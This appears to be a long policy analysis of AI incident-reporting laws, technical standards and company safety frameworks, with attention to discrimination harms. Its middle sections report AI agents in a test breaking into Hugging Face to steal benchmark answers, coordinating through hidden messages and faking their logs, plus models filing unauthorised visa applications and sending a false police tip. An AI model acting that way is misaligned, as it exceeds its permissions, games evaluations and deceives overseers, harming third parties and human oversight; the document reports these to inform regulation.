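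The provider must report a harm if there is a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it, and must report a death as soon as it suspects a link. A single well-documented case could meet that test, although the same case would rate "very low" under GRADE. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that enforce them. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report.

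It is less clear whether a company must report harm to one person's rights. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a guide from a compliance vendor, states that a breach must significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Article 3 contains no such condition. If the vendor's reading is right, a provider would not have to report that its system had refused one woman a benefit because of her nationality. It would have to report a thousand such refusals, but someone would first have to find the other cases.

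The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on the duty by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and asked for comments by November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but it does not appear to have issued a final version. The delay matters because authorities may struggle to apply the threshold for a serious incident uniformly, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warned before the Act took effect.

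Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission, "without undue delay", in the words of RGPD's *Article 55*. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 55*. The article sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice suggests between two and 15, depending on the harm.

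### Why the main European duty has no effect yet

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly because technical standards were late. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But it postponed only part of Chapter III of the Act, and the reporting duty is in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. An unofficial website's *Article 73* page still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the duty began.

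The duty probably binds nobody yet. The rule that decides which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so no system currently has that status. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, however, treats the duty as having applied since August 2026 to high-risk AI in regulated products.

A transitional rule in the Omnibus supports the same conclusion. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to the companies behind it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The provider of a system on sale today would therefore not have to report anything under Article 73, even if the tracker is right about the date. A court could still decide otherwise.

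Under the transitional rule, if the tool that rejected the bookkeeper stays much as it is, its developer may never have to report anything. Companies update software often, so many will eventually lose this exemption, but they will have a reason to argue that each update was minor. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### What counts in California and New York

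California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Both apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's amending bill lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and California's list is almost identical:

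- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

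The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon, such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Robodebt's unlawful debts came to more than a billion US dollars. Even if officials had run the scheme with a frontier model, it would probably not have qualified, because sending out notices for unlawful debts under official supervision is not one of these acts.

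New York's legislators did get stricter reporting terms than Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed California's terms, which give a company 15 days to report an incident that has definitely happened. The final law allows 72 hours and also applies when the company reasonably believes an incident has happened. Companies must therefore report with less certainty, but the threshold for how serious the incident must be is the same. An earlier New York bill would have required reports even when there was only a potential for serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*.

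| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish |
| EU Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
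| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after concluding or reasonably believing it happened | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |

Both states also require a company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws. In New York, only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

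Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in July 2026, effective at the start of 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a framework similar to California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law's main new feature is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028.

### Four events under the laws

| Event | EU Article 73, once it applies | EU Article 55, now | California and New York |
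|---|---|---|---|
| An agency's AI system refuses a woman a benefit because of her nationality | Probably, unless only large-scale breaches count | Only if a model with systemic risk contributed | No |
| Police arrest the wrong man after a face match | Perhaps, if the police or the software breached EU rights law | Normally no | No |
| A man kills himself after a chatbot encourages him | Normally no, because a general chatbot is not high-risk | Probably, if the model contributed to his death | Probably not |
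| An AI agent under test breaks into another company's system | Normally no | Uncertain | California's officials said no, and New York's definition suggests the same |

If Illinois has kept California's definition of an incident, its answers would be the same.

The EU Act treats an agency that builds its own system as the provider, so the Dutch tax office would have had to report its own childcare benefits model. But the office misled the data protection authority about nationality, so a legal duty to report would not have helped much unless officials had recognised the discrimination and been willing to admit it. The Act might not cover a European copy of Robodebt at all, because it defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and Robodebt only divided a yearly income by a number of fortnights.

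In the arrest case, a mistaken match does not by itself breach anyone's rights. If the police checked the man's alibi and released him within the hour, they may have acted lawfully. If they ignored it, the arrest may have been unlawful, but the software company would learn this only from the police, the man's lawyer or the news.

In the suicide case, the company would have to decide whether its model "indirectly" led to the death, which is hard to judge because the man had been ill for years. The American laws do cover a single death if it results from loss of control of a frontier model. Neither state's definition of an incident explains what losing control means, but a chatbot that gives terrible advice in an ordinary conversation probably doesn't qualify. From July 2027, another California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users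 to crisis services, but that figure won't count deaths.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between June and July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are models that act without supervision to pursue a goal. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a board where others had left secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

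In August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and Mission Local mentions none. The fourth kind, deception, is a closer fit, because the agents falsified records of what they had done. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously one of those. The deception would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The official may have been right that it didn't, though reasonable people could disagree, and the company is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported.

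OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance institute GovAI. It is less clear that the law required OpenAI to do so. The break-in would count as a serious incident only if it led to harm such as serious property damage or a breach of data protection law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research and development before putting them on the market, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model under test is exempt.

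The public learned the details because OpenAI published them and let outside researchers investigate. The researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but they have since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

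### Who may speak

A person harmed by an AI system cannot make the company file a report. Under the EU AI Act, though, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the relevant authority (RGPD, *Article 85*). The authority must take the complaint "into account" in its monitoring, but the article does not entitle the harmed person to an investigation or a decision. The reason given in the European Commission's *Recital 170* is that other laws already provide effective remedies. An organisation such as a disability charity could complain on her behalf, which might spare her some of the work.

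The AI Office handles complaints about certain systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying model. A mother who believes that ChatGPT encouraged her son's suicide could therefore complain through the Office's online tool. But she could not use it to complain that OpenAI had failed to report his death. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the tool excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. Only companies that build products on such a model have a formal channel for complaints about such breaches, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*.

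The mother would also have to give her name and contact details, whereas people who work with AI providers can report anonymously. The AI Office asks for names so it can check whether someone is entitled to complain. That may be reasonable for most people, but a migrant with an uncertain right to stay could easily decide that complaining is too risky.

California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the same offices that companies report to. A report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and state whether it involved a company's internal use of its model, which an outsider often wouldn't know. California's office "shall" review companies' reports but "may" review the public's, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, and New York's law uses the same two words.

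The rule ranks evidence by who sent it. It has a sensible purpose, because a public channel could fill up with complaints about wrong answers and broken apps. But an office could obey the law without ever opening a report from an injured person.

### Harm that nobody has measured

Under Article 73, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider or its customer becomes aware of the incident. This works for deaths but works poorly for discrimination, which often can't be seen in any single decision.

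Suppose 50 councils use the same AI system to assess benefit claims, and each has 20 disabled applicants a year. The system wrongly refuses 12 per cent of disabled applicants and 6 per cent of everyone else. Each council would wrongly refuse two or three disabled people a year instead of about one, and nobody would find that unusual. Across all 50 councils, about 120 disabled people would be wrongly refused instead of the 60 expected at the lower rate, far more than chance could plausibly explain. Only someone who combined the councils' records could see this, and the provider may hold no data on disability.

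Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to examine their data for likely biases and monitor their systems in use. The Omnibus also removes one excuse for not checking by letting more companies and public bodies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But a provider that checks only for bias by sex and ethnicity could still truthfully tell the authorities that it knew of no discrimination against people with slow speech.

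The bookkeeper's complaint could alert her employer to the problem, and the Act will require users of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider. But someone in the employer's personnel office would first have to recognise "your tool marked me down for speaking slowly" as a possible breach of discrimination law. Public bodies that enforce equality law may be more likely to recognise this. The Omnibus lets them obtain documents about a system through the market authority, which can ask the provider or user for them. But they cannot obtain results by disability if nobody has recorded them.

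### The case for narrow duties

Lawmakers have good reasons not to make companies report every harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots mishandled about 4 million American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. If companies had to report each one, officials would get about 11,000 reports a day and probably overlook the few that needed urgent action. After the Hugging Face break-in, California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

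Other laws cover many of these harms. People can sue over discrimination or a wrongful arrest, and families have sued OpenAI over suicides. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules will cover defective software. Article 73 requires makers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because they already report deaths and injuries under medical law.

The third worry is that a wide reporting duty would make companies less candid. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a good report may describe what failed, what engineers knew and when. Those details can help a regulator prevent the next incident, but they can also help a plaintiff win a lawsuit. Legislators have tried to reassure companies by keeping reports confidential. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU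 AI Act*, the Commission also says that a report about a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The overload argument is a convincing reason not to require reports of every bad reply, but a much weaker reason to leave out discrimination, because a company could report totals for each group once or twice a year. The argument from other laws has a bigger flaw, because most of those laws depend on a victim knowing what happened and proving it, and the bookkeeper can do neither. Confidentiality makes this worse, since a company might tell a regulator about a fault while the people harmed by it still believe they were just unlucky.

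### Proposals to widen the duties

GovAI wants reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would require independent investigations of the most serious events and specify which data developers must keep. To encourage early, frank reports, it suggests trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it discloses. It also wants developers to fix the faults they find and share the lessons with competitors.

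Hoefer describes American federal guidance from October 2026 that already asks for some of this, though compliance is voluntary. The guidance uses the term "control incident" for any serious step an agent takes without instructions that undermines its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. One probable example occurred when an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after a practice form failed to load.

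Even a short legal deadline would not guarantee quick warnings. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have covered the first two months, so companies also need a duty to look for such incidents.

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's basic approach of letting companies design their own risk management while government checks their claims. They present the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The definition of an incident therefore matters. If officials collect reports only of catastrophes and escaped agents, legislators will have better evidence about those dangers than about benefit refusals when they write the next law.

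GovAI's changes would have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable. They would do little for the woman refused a benefit or the man arrested by mistake, because they lower how severe a control failure must be to count but don't add new kinds of harm.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the amount of computing behind a model is a poor guide to its danger. They would instead judge it by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model cannot see what happens after somebody downloads it, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole chain of companies that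 supply and use AI.

They also call for making reporting less burdensome and documenting reporters' conflicts of interest. They focus mainly on agents and open models rather than discrimination. Still, a reporting duty on organisations that use AI would cover the employer that rejected the bookkeeper, which has her recording, her score and her unanswered request for a written alternative.

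## What technical standards ask for, and who writes them

Many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are vague. For example, a tool that scores job applicants must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. Companies usually look for such details in a technical standard, a document in which a committee of experts sets out an agreed way of doing something. The wording of a standard can determine whether a developer must talk to disabled applicants.

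Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish many AI standards jointly, and their drafting rules give certain verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company can therefore comply with a standard without following its recommendations. Annexes labelled "normative" are part of the standard proper, while those labelled "informative" are only there to help.

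### The American framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released as version 1.0 in January 2023, is voluntary, but it can still have legal effects. For example, a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially follow the framework or a comparable one.

The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Measure has 22 recommended actions and allows quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods, so interviews are as acceptable as benchmark scores. Its first action, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Measure*, is to choose metrics for the most significant risks and properly document any risks that the organisation "will not – or cannot" measure. A developer that follows this advice can't treat an unmeasured harm as zero, but it can document the harm and do nothing more.

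Another action in NIST's online playbook is to keep checking whether the metrics are appropriate, using reports of errors and of effects on affected communities. The bookkeeper's complaint could count here as evidence that agreement with recruiters is the wrong thing to measure. The framework also recommends giving users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes.

Under these provisions, organisations are to consult affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk can consult less. Another action, reproduced in Ankura's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, is to document "measurable performance improvements or declines" based on these consultations. Slow speakers' scores would fit that wording, but the bookkeeper's decision to stop applying for jobs would not.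 While NIST was still drafting the framework, the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argued that affected communities needed more than a "consultative" role, but NIST kept to consultation in the final text.

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST's website still has the 2023 version, which recommends "diverse and multidisciplinary perspectives". The provisions on affected communities use none of the terms the White House listed, so they could survive a revision.

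NIST's newer guidance is more technical. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, its draft voluntary practices for testing language models. The practices are meant to make benchmark results more valid, transparent and reproducible. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups welcomed the work and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers sent findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

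A companion publication, AI 800-3, offers better statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores, which NIST demonstrated on 22 models and three benchmarks. The methods address a weakness that Bean and colleagues found in most benchmark papers, but they can't make up for leaving a group out of a benchmark.

In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An employer could use it to build a test around slow speech. NIST (2026) invited comments from all stakeholders, but its examples were organisations that run evaluations and people who use the results, such as procurement specialists, and did not include the people the systems judge.

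### The international standards

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it complies, but the standard sets no pass mark for any system. India has adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

The standard allows qualitative evidence. It defines performance as a "measurable result" and notes that this can relate to quantitative or qualitative findings. Its definition of an interested party includes anyone who believes an organisation's decision affects them, so the bookkeeper would qualify without having proved anything. But the organisation determines which interested parties are relevant and which of their needs it will address.

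Organisations must assess and document how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. They must also design risk assessments that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated, and set objectives that are measurable "if practicable". A developer could meet these requirements with well-run interviews, but a test score makes it easier to show that two results are comparable.

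One annex lists controls, which are measures for managing risk. One control is to give outsiders a way to report harm from an AI system, though a company may omit it if it explains why. The guidance on this control is a single sentence, while the guidance on concerns raised by an organisation's own workers lists eight features of a good reporting system, including anonymity, qualified staff, powers to investigate and protection from reprisals. A programmer who suspects that the screening tool is unfair may therefore have a much better way to complain than an applicant it rejects.

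The guidance on disability could help or hurt the bookkeeper. It recommends taking account of the protection needs of "impaired persons", among others. But it also recommends recording any "acceptable factors" that explain why a system misses its performance target, such as background noise in speech recognition. A developer might add impaired speech to that list, although the guidance recommends that the developer document how it will deal with the poor performance.

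ISO/IEC 42005 gives more detailed advice on impact assessments but sets no requirements, so a company can't fail it. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), lists examples of people who might contribute to an assessment: research, marketing, sales, security, operations and legal staff, labour representatives, and "other relevant interested parties". Rejected applicants could be included only under that last phrase.

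| Text | Requires | Recommends | Leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Nothing | Consulting affected communities and letting them appeal | How much consultation its tolerance for risk calls for |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assessing and documenting effects on people | Considering the needs of disabled people, and consulting experts or users where necessary | Whether to adopt the control on outside reports, if it justifies leaving it out |
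| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nothing | A documented process for assessing impacts | Which outsiders contribute |

### Why numbers are easier to audit

Suppose an auditor has two days to examine the developer of the screening tool. The developer reports 92 per cent agreement with recruiters. The auditor can ask for the test recordings, run the software on them again and compare the result with the developer's target. Another auditor who did the same should get the same figure.

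The study of thirty disabled job-seekers is harder to check. The researcher may have promised confidentiality, in which case the auditor can't read the transcripts, and a different interviewer might have gotten different answers. There is also no agreed pass mark for a finding such as "eleven people closed the page". The auditor will probably check only that the interviews took place and that managers discussed the report.

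The developer's figure is easier to check partly because it measures something narrower. Rerunning the test shows that the developer calculated 92 per cent correctly, but not that agreement with recruiters is a good measure or that 92 per cent is high enough. Benchmarks often inform the thresholds in standards, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, but they rarely define what is adequate for a particular policy.

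Auditors can check how a company handles testimony without deciding who is right. Suppose a company received 60 complaints in a year and closed six without investigating them. An auditor who picks 20 at random and asks what the company did about each has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six. With a sample of ten, the chance is 68 per cent. The auditor needs only a complete log with a reason for each decision, which a standard could easily require.

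### How a European standard is made

The EU gives some standards more legal force than an ISO certificate has. If a system meets one of these harmonised standards, authorities presume that it meets the matching requirement of the AI Act.

The European Commission starts the process by sending a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrical matters, which can accept or refuse it. Their members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. Each country gathers its own experts and sends delegates to a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which writes the draft. The delegates aim for consensus, which means that no important interest group keeps opposing the draft on a substantial point. National bodies then collect comments, the committee revises the draft, and the members normally hold a weighted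 vote. Finally, the Commission checks the standard against its request and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only once the standard is listed.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Where applicable, the standards must contain "objectively verifiable criteria" and ways to assess compliance. CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise on fundamental rights and report on how they involved groups such as consumers. For accuracy, the Commission wants providers to select, declare and reliably measure their own metrics, taking account of risks to people's rights. The developer of the screening tool might still select agreement with recruiters as its accuracy metric.

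The Commission allows CEN and CENELEC to reuse international standards only if they fit the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 fits poorly because it defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad and may concern the company's own objectives. Under the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A discrimination claim too small to matter to a company's finances could still involve serious harm to the person who brings it.

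CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In June 2025 the Commission issued a new request that gave them about ten weeks, and they missed that deadline too. That October they adopted emergency measures for the late standards, including smaller drafting groups and permission to skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well. These measures may save months, but they leave outsiders fewer chances to object.

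The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was still the only harmonised standard for the Act that month. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything." The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had gone out for comment in May. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore already be presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but no harmonised standard yet covers whether its tool misjudges slow speech.

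The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explicitly required providers to address risks to fundamental rights. But it put the procedures for consulting people at risk about those rights in an informative annex, which providers could treat as optional.

### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of JTC 21 in a January 2025 report. Of 143 members, 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and about a tenth from civil society, with academics among the rest. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has an interest in this result, and a headcount doesn't show who wrote which clause. Companies have good reasons to take part, since their engineers know what developers can test and will have to apply the standards. But delegates who work for companies are unlikely to have been rejected by a screening tool because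 of how they speak.

EU law gives a few European organisations the right to help write standards, without a vote. They include ANEC for consumers and the European Trade Union Confederation for workers. ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. None of the organisations with this right exists mainly to represent disabled people, migrants or victims of racism. Groups that do can try to join through a national body or apply for a separate form of access, but they then have to find staff to do the work.

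In a 2023 study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Christine Galvagna examined why civil society groups rarely join this work. The obstacles included the time it takes, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. As a rough estimate, a small charity's employee who attends a two-hour meeting and reads drafts for three hours each week would spend 230 hours over 46 weeks, or about six working weeks a year, on one standard. Following all ten areas in the Commission's request at that rate would take 2,300 hours, more than a full-time job.

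Language and cost also make it harder to take part. CEN and CENELEC issue official versions in English, French and German. Slovenia's standards body gave the draft of EN 18286 a Slovenian title and cover but offered the text only in those three languages. The German edition of the draft costs at least 149.80 euros, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). ISO/IEC (2025) charge 181 Swiss francs for the 39 pages of ISO/IEC 42005. Some national bodies let people read drafts free during the consultation. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, so people can now ask the Commission for copies. But by the time a standard is harmonised, it is too late to comment on the draft.

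### Can a standard contain a right?

Some legal scholars think bodies like CEN and CENELEC should not make decisions about rights. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, that much of its real rule-making would happen in standards committees with little experience of fundamental rights. ANEC has also argued that standards should cover technical details and leave legislators and courts to define rights.

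A deeper objection is that a right may depend on circumstances that no threshold can capture. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies have used since 1978, a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. If the screening tool passes 50 per cent of non-disabled applicants and 41 per cent of disabled ones, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool meets the rule, even though 90 fewer of every 1,000 disabled applicants get through than would at the higher rate. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that European courts have no fixed threshold and judge each case in context, including whether the employer had a good enough reason for the difference.

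EU employment law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled person where a particular case calls for them, unless the burden would be disproportionate. The bookkeeper asked for a written alternative and got no reply, so her employer might have broken the law even if disabled and non-disabled applicants passed at the same rate.

Standard-makers reply that companies will build these systems anyway and need standards they can apply. CEN-CENELEC argue that standards turn regulation into practices engineers can use. Without a shared test, each developer could invent one that suits its own product, and customers and regulators could not compare the results.

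The best evidence for their view comes from accessibility. EN 301 549, a European standard for digital products, covers users who need to operate a product without speaking. EU law relies on this standard for public-sector websites. If the same principle had applied to the bookkeeper's application, she might have had her written alternative without complaining. The standard's drafters only had to know that some people cannot use their voice and describe what a product should offer them, without settling what equality means.

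Courts and governments can also correct a standard. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that it can interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. Governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, and the AI Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements, so a company that follows a harmonised standard can still lose a discrimination case.

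But a court can correct a standard only after somebody brings a case. To show that a certified tool breached the AI Act, an applicant would have to overcome the presumption that it complies, using evidence that the developer probably holds. Subpostmasters faced a similar problem when courts presumed that Horizon worked. A harmonised standard could reduce this problem by requiring providers to keep complaints, record results for disabled people separately, and hand over both when someone challenges the system.

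## What company safety frameworks and outside evaluators accept as evidence

Companies that build the most capable AI models write their own safety frameworks, which set out how they test their models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

Company safety frameworks mostly deal with catastrophes. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define a catastrophe as at least 10,000 deaths or 100 billion dollars in economic costs, a threshold they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. There is no universal standard for how much risk is acceptable, so each company decides for itself.

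### Three frameworks

| Framework | Main harms covered | What moves a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Models that act against their operators' intentions, automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons | A written argument that draws on tests, monitoring, human trials, staff surveys and incidents |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Automated tests, then closer study such as expert red-teaming, then advice from an internal safety group |
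| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that evade control | Early-warning tests against set capability levels, then a review of the safeguards |

In red-teaming, experts try to make a model do something dangerous. All three companies also rely on judgement, because someone has to interpret the test results.

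OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, severe, measurable, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or impossible to undo. A chatbot's gradual effect on a lonely user would probably fail the last condition, and discrimination in hiring is not new. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense, since nobody can apply a threshold they cannot test, but it leaves a danger without a threshold until somebody invents a test for it.

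Google DeepMind's list comes closest to the harms that ordinary users report, because it includes a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, but the harm still has to be on a severe scale.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for eight claims about misaligned models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways the argument might be wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that the latest version of the company's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Unfavorable evidence may therefore have more effect on what Anthropic has to explain than on what it has to do.

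Trials with human participants can still lead to action. Amodei attributes Anthropic's strict biological safeguards to worrying results in such trials, and to the company having seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 after a trial in which people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on a dangerous planning task as people with only the internet. It acted because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the company's threshold, though it had not established that it was.

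None of the three frameworks has a threshold that users' complaints can trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI do have channels for employees who think the company is breaking its framework.

Companies deal with bias, discrimination and users' wellbeing in documents other than their safety frameworks. Their system cards for new models often include scores on stereotyping tests such as BBQ and, more recently, on conversations about suicide. Their usage policies forbid customers to use the models for unlawful discrimination. When OpenAI published its mental-health figures in October 2025, it also added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. These are real checks, but a bad result on a bias test does not by itself trigger the response that a framework prescribes for a dangerous biological capability.

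### The European code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025. Its safety chapter helps companies meet their duties under the AI Act for models with systemic risk, and names four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The company has to identify other risks itself. It must consider dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide whether any of them is a systemic risk of its model. The code mentions non-discrimination and public mental health as examples. If the company concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, the code does not require it to analyse discrimination any further.

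The late 2024 drafts of the code put large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company would have to assess, but the March 2025 draft moved it to a list of optional risks. Civil society groups objected. The final code requires companies to consider fundamental rights but still leaves discrimination off the compulsory list.

This is reasonable in one respect, because the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and *Gender Shades* found bias in far simpler software. But an advanced model can spread a single bias unusually widely. If hundreds of employers build screening tools on the same model, an applicant it marks down cannot avoid the bias by applying to another of them. The same model might have caused all four of the bookkeeper's rejections.

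The code also comes closest to giving users' reports a formal role. It requires companies to monitor models after release, and its examples of how include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and regular talks with affected people. However, the purpose of this monitoring is to assess systemic risks, so a company that has already decided that discrimination is not one of them has no duty under the code to look for it in users' reports.

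### How safety researchers rank evidence

Alaga and his colleagues propose a rubric for grading the frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. One is credibility, meaning how likely a framework would be to keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Graders ask whether the framework has a clear causal account of how it works, whether empirical evidence supports that account, and whether experts agree with it. Alaga and his colleagues call expert opinion "a weaker indicator than empirical evidence" because experts may be biased and may not reach a consensus.

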